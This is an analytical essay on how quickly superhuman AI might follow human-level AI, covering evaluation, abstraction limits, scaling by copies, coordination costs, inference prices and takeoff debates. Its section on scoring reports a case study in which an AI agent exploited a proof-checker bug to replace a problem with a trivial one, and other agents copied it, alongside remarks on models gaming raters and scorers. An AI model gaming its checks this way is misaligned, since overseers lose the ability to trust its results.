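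A model that imitates people can still become more accurate than they are, though. Suppose eleven doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that learns from all eleven and always gives the most common answer will be right about 92% of the time. Real doctors went to similar medical schools and share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Pooling also can't correct an error that everyone makes, and to do that a model needs information that isn't in the text.

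A model can't get new information simply by writing more text itself. When developers train a model on its own unfiltered output, generation after generation, performance levels off or gets worse. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, shows what has to be added. It started from the rules, with no human games. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, and it usually found better moves than the network had proposed. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network made the next search better. The new information came from the search and the result of each game, and neither depended on how well people play.

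Developers do something similar with language models. On a verifiable task, meaning one whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably, a model can make many attempts, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer selects among them. Although the model learned to program from human code, the system has found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices than the ones people had written.

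More data can come from simulations and from the millions of people who use these models, particularly when a model spends extra computation to improve its first answer. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for tasks where answers can be checked reliably, because more computing power then produces more data.

### Scoring work that nobody can judge

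Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won. Programs can have tests, and formal proofs have proof checkers, but most work has no such check. Genewein and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "evaluation problem". While a model is worse than the experts, developers can compare its answers with theirs. Once it is better, this fails because a correct answer that the experts missed looks like a mistake. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a model can earn high ratings by being persuasive. Automatic scorers are quick, but a capable system under strong pressure to score well tends to find their bugs.

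Even formal proof has this weakness. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it swap the problem for a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training on the checker's verdicts would have made the agents better at cheating but not at mathematics.

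Some methods can partly measure AI ability above human level. Competition gives a score with no upper limit, so chess programs far stronger than any person can still be rated. AI can write new tests and help people check long answers. Developers could also judge systems by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but the feedback would be sparse and slow. Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general ability above human level as an unsolved problem.

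I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would face this problem as soon as it designed a successor, because someone or something has to establish that the successor is better. People can judge plenty of work that they couldn't have done, such as a drug that cures patients or a bridge that carries traffic, so any ceiling would probably lie somewhat above human level, and much further above it in some skills than in others. The problem would hardly affect mathematics, but it might affect political strategy early, because the results take years to appear and have many causes. ASI in the strict sense has to cover virtually every skill, so a few skills that are hard to score could delay it for years while AI far exceeded human level in the others.

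### Concepts that nobody has formed

The most ambitious argument for a ceiling comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that AI trained mainly on the products of human thought can't get beyond human concepts. People formed ideas such as force and causality by interacting with the world, whereas a language model learns them from what people wrote. In his view, computation alone can't produce basic new concepts, because producing them takes an agent with experience to connect symbols to physical reality. If so, a model might have a far better memory than any person and recombine existing ideas faster, but never add a new one.

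Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

They are probably right about the model, but no person could have done it either. Getting from Newton's laws to Einstein's theory of gravity took many people more than two centuries. A model that failed this test would have fallen short of what a civilisation can do, which is far above human level. The model in the thought experiment also can't do experiments. If it fails for that reason, letting AI systems gather their own data from instruments and laboratories would fix the problem, so the failure would not show a limit on what machines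 can think.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test for a single mind, which is to give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Hassabis thought AI at the time clearly could not do this. The test would be hard to run properly, because modern training text includes explanations of relativity, and there is far less text from before Einstein to train on.

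Results from 2026 are strong evidence against a general ceiling that would keep models trained on human work from ever surpassing the people who produced it. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, including one showing that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's systems also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take control of a computer, and drafted fixes for them. People had missed these flaws even though anyone can inspect Linux's code.

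These results do not rule out Lerchner's narrower barrier. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity to explain why. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2016 with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert commentators. Transformative creativity creates a new framework, such as quantum theory or Cubism. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far, including its new theorems, belong mostly to the first two kinds, since people had already invented Go, stated the conjectures and defined the terms.

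That classification seems fair, though the boundary isn't sharp. A proof of an old conjecture can introduce an idea that later becomes a field, and it may take mathematicians years to find out whether any of the recent proofs did. Most people, including most scientists, never create a new framework. A machine that couldn't create one might still beat nearly every expert at nearly everything they do. It might fail to count as ASI only because ASI has to cover the rarest human achievements.

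If the barrier is real, it may mainly slow progress, lengthening the interval without making it permanent. New concepts about the physical world need testing, and an AI that can propose a law in seconds still has to wait for chemicals to react and organisms to grow. Genewein and colleagues suggest that progress could then be limited to the pace of experimental science.

They also doubt that a ceiling on individual models would hold AI at human level. A research institute solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a large group of AGIs might do the same. A lasting plateau would require both that no single model gets past human level and that running millions of them together adds little.

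## How speed and copying turn human-level ability into superhuman output

The computers that train an AGI could then run many copies of it, each thinking faster than a person. Some people argue that so many human-level workers would already amount to a superintelligence. If so, ASI could follow AGI within weeks, without anyone building a better model.

### What a program can do that a brain can't

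An AI is a program, and Genewein and colleagues trace most of its advantages over people to that fact. It can run on any computer that is powerful enough, and its operators can speed it up, pause it or copy it. These advantages grow as computers improve, and none of them requires the AI to be cleverer than a person.

An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person does ten days of thinking in one. Extra thinking time also tends to improve answers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared AI models to people taking the SAT, an American college entrance exam, who do much better with five hours than with five minutes (interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026). There is a limit to how fast one copy can run, though, because a language model produces each word from the words before it, and adding chips doesn't remove that dependence.

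Copying an AI adds workers, and a copy can include the AI's memory as well as its code, so it starts with everything the original has learned. Every human tax lawyer needs years of training, but an AI would have to learn tax law only once. Genewein and colleagues imagine developers who train one specialist by replaying many lifetimes' worth of experience, start as many copies as they need, and stop them later without losing anything.

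An AI can also work with more information at once. Today's language models read several books in seconds and can refer to all of them while they work, where a person would have to keep looking things up.

Copies can keep sharing what they learn after they separate. If each one keeps a record of its work, the others can train on it. Identical copies can also average the changes that learning makes to their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so that each benefits from what all of them learned. For some skills, though, a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide. Sharing what they learn also assumes that the AI can keep learning on the job, and Cotra saw this as one of the weaknesses of the models of early 2026.

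Brains may also have some advantages. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they communicate so slowly. An AI that can exchange huge amounts of data with its copies may need such models less, although it seems to acquire at least some of them through training on human writing.

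### How many copies one cluster could run

A rough calculation gives the number of copies. To generate one token, which is a word or part of a word, a computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If a cluster of chips does this in time T, it performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by the 2N operations that each new token costs gives the number of tokens the cluster can generate per second:

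(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

If each copy generates s tokens a second, the number of copies is

3D / (T × s)

The result doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needed a bigger cluster to train in the same time.

Suppose developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The same cluster can generate about 11.6 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at ten tokens a second each. Generation often uses hardware less efficiently than training does. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster can run about 120,000 copies.

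The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. If that stage took as many operations as the first and both still fitted into the 90 days, the cluster would have to be twice as powerful, and it could run twice as many copies. The formula also leaves out long reasoning, which reduces useful output. A model that writes nine tokens of private reasoning for each token of finished work delivers only one useful token a second in this example, and each token takes more computation as the text the model has to look back over grows.

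Memory is the other limit, because each copy needs its own record of what it has read and written. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) note in *s³*, a paper on training groups of AI agents, that long records fill a server's memory and reduce the number of agents that can generate at once. Since long reasoning and memory both lower the number, 120,000 is probably the safer of the two figures.

The same cluster could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. At 40 tokens a second each, it would run about 290,000 copies instead of 1.2 million. According to Patel, the OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or about 41 tokens per agent per second. That run would have taken up 3.5% of the example cluster's capacity, or 35% at the lower efficiency.

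The number of workers each copy matches is harder to estimate. Patel equated those 130 billion tokens with 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking, which implies about 4.5 tokens per second of working time. A copy running at ten tokens a second would think about twice as fast as a person and could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it would do the work of about nine people. On this conversion, 1.2 million copies match about eleven million full-time workers, and 120,000 copies match about one million. Nobody really knows how many tokens correspond to a human thought, so either figure could be off by a factor of ten.

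### Whether a million AGIs would already be an ASI

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI might resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. The definition of AGI doesn't require genius, and Genewein and colleagues imagine a similar workforce at human level, with millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster thanks to better hardware and software. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to ASI. AISafety.info, an educational website, applies the idea to a whole economy, which would run faster than ours if people could create, speed up and copy its workers.

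Genewein and colleagues set the minimum for ASI at outdoing about 100,000 person-years of expert work. An AI workforce equal to eleven million people would do that much work in about three days, and one equal to a million people would take five weeks. On quantity alone, the first AGI would meet the minimum almost as soon as its developers finished training it and started running it on the cluster, provided they were willing to pay for that.

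The comparison sets human-level workers against experts, which overstates what the machines could do. But the first AGI would already be superhuman at many skills, so its copies would be much better workers than the median human. The larger assumption is that person-years of work add up, which is true for translating a million letters but often not for other tasks.

### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a fixed task. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the task gets faster by a factor of

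1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

| Share that can't be divided | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1,000,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, the total gain is at most tenfold, and the first thousand workers provide nearly all of that gain. Any ten-year project that includes a year of unavoidable waiting would therefore fall just short of the tenfold speed-up in Genewein and colleagues' description of ASI.

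*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the performance of agent teams with this formula's predictions. The teams wrote a mathematics library, built a data analysis pipeline and drew images in code. Each task had versions in which 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could be done in parallel, which limits the speedup to 10, 2 or 1.25 times respectively. As the formula predicts, adding agents generally helped most on the highly parallel versions, though the size of the gain depended on the model.

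Faster thinking shortens some of the work that copying can't. Suppose 60% of the time a research project takes is spent on thinking that many copies can share, 30% on thinking that has to happen in order, and 10% on waiting for experiments. Unlimited copies reduce the first part to almost nothing, making the project 2.5 times as fast. If each copy also thinks ten times as fast as a person, the ordered thinking shrinks from 30% to 3% of the original time. The experiments still take 10%, so the whole project becomes 7.7 times as fast.

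The structure of a real project is too complicated to capture in one percentage. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. A coordinator assigns new agents to whichever steps are ready. Extra agents help while many steps are ready, but they sit idle when all the remaining work depends on one unfinished step.

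Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. A large workforce can run many projects at once and change its methods, for instance by simulating a thousand designs and then building and testing only the best two. The law therefore limits how quickly a million AGIs could cure one disease much more than it limits how many diseases they could work on.

### What it costs to work together

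Workers who share a task have to keep each other informed, which makes them less efficient. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises *Swarm Scaling*, a September 2026 essay in which Ord estimates this loss of efficiency for AI agents. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists have seen the same loss in large groups of people and call it "stepping on toes".

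A million is 10⁶, so if Ord's rate held that far, a million agents would match one agent with about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens (3⁶ to 5⁶). That would still be an enormous gain, but more than 98% of the tokens would be wasted. Amdahl's law would also limit the gain on any task with steps that can't overlap. Nobody has tested teams of this size. Brown told Patel that there is little good science even on teams of the size OpenAI used, and that parallel agents are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer because no single agent has all the context.

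Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to run as a company, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. The copies share files and a message board. The researchers compared the company with a single agent made to keep working until it had written as many tokens, and with eight agents that never communicated, from whose answers another copy picked the best. Averaged over twelve tests, the three methods scored about the same. The company took roughly a third as long as the single agent and a little over half as long as the separate ones, so its organisation mainly saved time.

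The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Olympiad-style proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Hard programming (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

On long projects, coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. It would have reached 96% if it had grown in proportion to the number of colleagues. The companies avoided this by developing a hierarchy. During training on software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%, and the other specialists mostly followed the lead's work. Genewein and colleagues expect AI organisations to need less hierarchy than human ones, since an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. These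 teams developed a hierarchy even though they had at most nine members. But the leads spent most of their effort writing code, and their colleagues kept up by reading the full record of a lead's work, which no human firm can offer.

Eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one, or about 3.9 times as much when the task was open-ended. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and the increase may have been less than eightfold partly because the count of workers left out the chief executive, who also did some of the work.

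Jha and colleagues use two formulas to explain why larger teams do better on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose each of N agents holds one piece of information, and one agent has to collect them all. If each of the other agents' pieces reaches it with probability q, it collects the full set with probability qᴺ⁻¹. At q = 95%, this is 86% for a team of four and 0.6% for a team of a hundred. If instead each agent could solve the problem alone with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1%, this is 4% for a team of four and 63% for a team of a hundred.

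But agents can learn to coordinate better. Jha and colleagues trained groups of four very small models with no assigned roles and let them decide when to send and read messages. In groups of eight, the trained agents solved over 25 times as many information-gathering problems as the best alternative method. In a search through a maze of rooms, communication cut repeated work by nearly half and raised the success rate by up to 9.4 percentage points compared with agents working separately. Training also seems to have mattered for the simulated company. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same structure without training them for it, each did worse on 12 of 16 tests. Ord's estimate therefore describes the agents of 2026, and later ones may waste less.

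Markets might coordinate more agents than any manager could. Genewein and colleagues describe economies of agents in which prices and auctions direct the work, so nobody has to understand all of it. Eric Baum proposed building a mind from an economy of simple agents in 1996, and *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi and colleagues, applies his idea to language models. Nobody yet knows whether an economy of a million agents would waste less effort than a hierarchy of the same size.

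### Copies that make the same mistakes

A hundred people with different backgrounds catch more errors than a hundred copies of one person, because whatever misled the first copy will probably mislead the others. Statistics gives the size of the loss in a simple case. If n equally good estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent opinions.

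*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in practice. The Ringelmann effect is the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as more of them join in. The method uses two numbers from a small trial to predict how many agents in a larger team would contribute independent evidence. Some teams have a hard ceiling like the one above, while in others each new agent keeps adding something.

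Teams can also get worse as they grow. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams whose members all ran on the same model. It found that performance typically rose to a peak and then fell, while token use grew with the square of team size. Logical reasoning showed little or no initial rise. One model's accuracy fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight, because a single inconsistent step can spoil a chain of reasoning. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams a memory that lasted from one task to the next, and found that teams of five overtook teams of seven after about the fifth task.

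Identical copies of a model don't automatically cooperate either. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies of their model choose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to take part. During training, the share choosing to take part fell from 98% to 56%, and the copies' written reasoning focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff. This counts against the idea that a million copies would naturally coordinate, although stronger models might do so, and their operators could simply assign the work.

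Shared errors do less harm when someone can check the answer, because then only one copy has to get it right. But if no copy can think of the solution, p in the search formula is zero for all of them, and adding more copies doesn't help. Developers can make copies differ by giving them different instructions, reading and experience. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group built from one model can gain this way.

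### Whether ordinary minds add up to an exceptional one

A thousand average chess players who discuss every move would probably still lose to the world champion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) similarly argues that extra AI agents are useful mainly for speed. They solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he would like more data and expects to update his view as it comes in.

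Some evidence suggests that teams don't make full use of the talent they have. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called a task disjunctive if a group succeeds whenever one of its members does. On such a task, a perfectly organised group should do at least as well as its best member. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which applies Steiner's categories to language models, cites work by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of models did worse than their best member.

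How much extra copies help with a hard problem depends on whether it breaks into steps. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and an ordinary mathematician has a one in 10,000 chance of finding each. If people or machines can recognise each idea as progress, 100,000 copies will almost certainly find the first, share it and move on to the next, finishing in five rounds. If the ideas are worthless until one mind has had all five, each copy's chance is one in 10²⁰, and even a million copies would almost certainly fail. Much of science looks more like the first case. For example, most of the steps from Newton to Einstein were recognisable as progress at the time. Judging a political crisis may be closer to the second.

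The Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of agents can work productively on one very hard problem, and Patel was surprised that they didn't lose more of their effort to coordination. But those agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that may have been exceptionally good at mathematics even as a single agent, so the proof is strong evidence of what many excellent agents can do together but much weaker evidence about agents of ordinary ability.

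A million AGIs would probably outdo any human organisation immediately at work that is easy to divide and check, such as writing and testing software. ASI has to cover virtually all tasks, including those that depend on slow experiments or one person's exceptional judgement, so AGI at scale could fall short for some time. Adding copies alone would close the gap slowly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and all of it goes into more copies, Ord's estimate implies that the workforce becomes three to five times as productive each year. If the workforce had to become a hundred times as productive to match ASI, that would take three to four years, compared with two if output grew in proportion to the number of copies. Developers would probably reach ASI sooner by using some of the compute to train a better model.

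## Whether high cost and slow adoption would limit human-level AI

High costs and slow adoption could keep human-level AI from having much economic effect for years after it exists. An AI that can do any job is of little use to an employer if it costs two hundred times as much as a human worker, and even a cheap one has no economic effect until someone uses it. But the interval between human-level and superhuman AI could still be short, because the arrival of superhuman AI depends mostly on AI developers, who may pay for expensive AI well before other employers do.

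### Human-level at any cost, and at human cost

AI can be human-level at any cost or at human cost, which means for no more than the wage of the person it matches. An AI that imitated one person for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense. Grace thought the expensive kind could plausibly arrive years before the affordable kind and should arguably be much less exciting economically, though people often imagine the two arriving together.

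AI Impacts links the two meanings to different consequences. Human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will react to a machine that can match them, and whether such a machine might take resources illegally and cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost matters for jobs, very fast economic growth and an intelligence explosion from ordinary, legitimate AI development.

Experts surveyed in 2016 and 2022 were asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their forecasts therefore include the time it takes for prices to fall, but not the time it takes companies to start using the machines.

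### From the first price to the wage

If the price of AI falls at a steady rate, a short formula gives the delay between the two kinds. Suppose AI costs *C* for the work a person does in an hour, the person earns *W* an hour, and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the AI costs C / fᵗ. Setting this equal to the wage gives

t = ln(C / W) / ln(f)

For AI that starts at $10,000 an hour and competes with a $50 wage, the price has to fall 200-fold:

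| Yearly fall in price | Years until AI costs $50 an hour |
|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.8 |
| Tenfold | 2.3 |
| Thirteenfold | 2.1 |

AI Impacts considered it hard to say anything useful about this delay, because an early system might be several orders of magnitude more expensive than a person, or much slower. The starting price is still unknown, but even a tenfold error in it changes the delay little if the price falls quickly. Starting at $100,000 an hour instead of $10,000 adds one year if the price falls tenfold a year, and about 1.7 years if it falls fourfold a year.

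Well-paid work becomes worth automating first, because the AI's cost has less far to fall before it matches the worker's wage. If that cost fell tenfold each year, then after 1.3 years the $10,000 AI would compete with someone who charges $500 an hour.

The formula assumes that the AI works alone. If a person has to check its work, at a cost of $45 for every hour of work the AI replaces, the AI has to cost less than $5 for that hour. Reaching that price takes 3.3 years instead of 2.3 if costs fall tenfold each year. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the AI never saves money, however cheap it gets. Tasks with quick, reliable checks are therefore cheaper to automate, as well as easier to train AI on.

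### How fast prices have fallen

Genewein and colleagues chose the fourfold rate as a conservative figure. The yearly gains in hardware and algorithms that count toward effective compute would together cut the cost 4.5-fold, which they describe as "at least" fourfold. At the fourfold rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

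The prices that customers pay have fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper used the total cost of running each test because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, based on the price per token, ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI published the thirteenfold rate in September 2026.

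Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits, but that can't go on forever. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which probably sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can run them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

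That figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate of 3.22-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. If hardware adds another factor of 1.3 a year, as the paper assumes, closing the 200-fold gap takes 3.7 years at the central estimate and between 2.4 and 7.6 years across the confidence interval.

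The price of an ability seems to fall fastest when only the best models have it. On the same science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The first AGI would be at the top of the range when it appeared, and a 31-fold yearly fall would close the 200-fold gap in about a year and a half. But this evidence comes from one test over a year and a half, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

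### Why the first AGI might be expensive

The newest abilities have become more expensive, even as older ones have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers built larger models and let them reason for longer. About half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

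A single copy of an AGI probably wouldn't cost $10,000 an hour. The cluster in the earlier example could run 120,000 copies of the model it had trained. If the 90-day training run cost $1 billion, the cluster costs about $460,000 an hour, or less than $4 per copy. The price would reach $10,000 only if an hour of human work took about 2,600 copies running for an hour. This could happen if the AI reached human level only by making thousands of attempts or reasoning at enormous length.

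In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for signs that AI was heading that way. The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, they ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

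Costs rose steeply as agents approached the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task that took a person less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. If so, agents would be able to do the tasks on METR's trend well before it was affordable to use them for those tasks.

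Ord cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an older, expensive model. The method probably also overstates hourly costs. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so an agent's two-hour horizon can partly reflect success at some eight-hour tasks. Those successes need a large budget, and dividing that budget by two hours makes ordinary two-hour tasks look more expensive than they are.

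Taken at face value, the figures still imply only a short delay. The price for o3 has to fall from $350 to $120, which takes about nine months if prices fall fourfold a year and less than six if they fall tenfold. The delay would be much longer if hourly costs kept rising until AGI arrived. Costs that started at $100 an hour and tripled every year would reach $8,100 after four years, close to the $10,000 in the example.

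Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to Ord's related argument that reinforcement learning helps models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI agreed with much of this, but pointed out that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at their release, and so had left out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

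The fall in AI costs could slow down. Epoch AI expects that below some size, a model is too small to be a good general agent however well it is trained. Genewein and colleagues add that a large share of useful work might require the newest and largest models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. A company that needs to beat a rival's AI can't save money by using an older model.

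### Expensive work that was still worth buying

Buyers will pay more for an AI's work than a person's wage if the result is worth more. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The model worked for 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use.

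That is about $1,700 an hour, more than thirty times the $50 wage in the example. But $100,000 would also pay someone on that wage for a year, and the experts had not found the attack in two years. An hourly rate is misleading when the machine does far more in an hour than a person would, so *C* in the formula has to be the cost of a given amount of work. If a buyer values that work at *V*, the delay is ln(C / V) / ln(f), or zero if *V* is already greater than *C*.

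Finding a flaw in a standard before governments and companies adopt it can save far more than $100,000, so HAWK is an exception to Grace's expectation that AI at any cost would be economically unexciting. But most wages pay for routine work worth little more than the wage, so very expensive AI would at first do a small number of valuable tasks, many of them in research, security and finance.

### Whether output would double in four years first

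If AI became both human-level and cheap, economists would expect output to rise, but AI researchers disagree about whether it would rise much before ASI arrived. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so on Christiano's view the change would be obvious for several years.

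He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which he expected to have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. Investors would also have a strong incentive to build the slightly worse one. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world, and collecting the profits in the meantime.

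Economic history mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are very rough. The record since then gives Christiano's view reasonable initial support.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He accepted that every powerful system has a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor has nearly as much effect. As examples, he said that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but don't get 10% of the way to the Moon.

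Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change that hadn't benefited any earlier generation could greatly improve those skills. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness and would normally make an easy improvement as soon as they could. Yudkowsky thought this argument explained why AI might develop differently, but was not a positive reason to expect its economic effects to be smooth.

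His other argument, about adoption, doesn't depend on AI making sudden jumps. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Governments could also raise output enormously by allowing more migration and house building, but they don't, and they could forbid AI to build houses too. An AI research project would be far ahead of anything on sale, so the decisive system could exist before companies made much use of earlier ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky seriously thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

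Christiano expected the deployment lag to shrink gradually, because current AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI would be quick, and AI of intermediate power should fall in between. That is reasonable for software that an office worker can just start using, but less so where a law requires a human doctor or driver, because better AI doesn't change the law. Christiano wasn't certain, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

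Evidence up to 2026 partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that produce AI models had grown extremely fast and accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Imperfect AI has therefore found buyers, as Christiano's argument predicts. But most firms used AI very little or not at all, and its effects on productivity looked small, as Yudkowsky's point about adoption would suggest. Both results are weak evidence about how growth would look just before ASI.

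Output is also an unreliable measure of the interval. Suppose AGI arrives, ASI follows five years later, and most employers need ten years to adopt a new technology. Growth might rise to only 5% a year during those five years, so output would not double over any four of them. If ASI then doubled output within a year, this would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though human-level AI had existed for five years.

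### Organisations that change slowly

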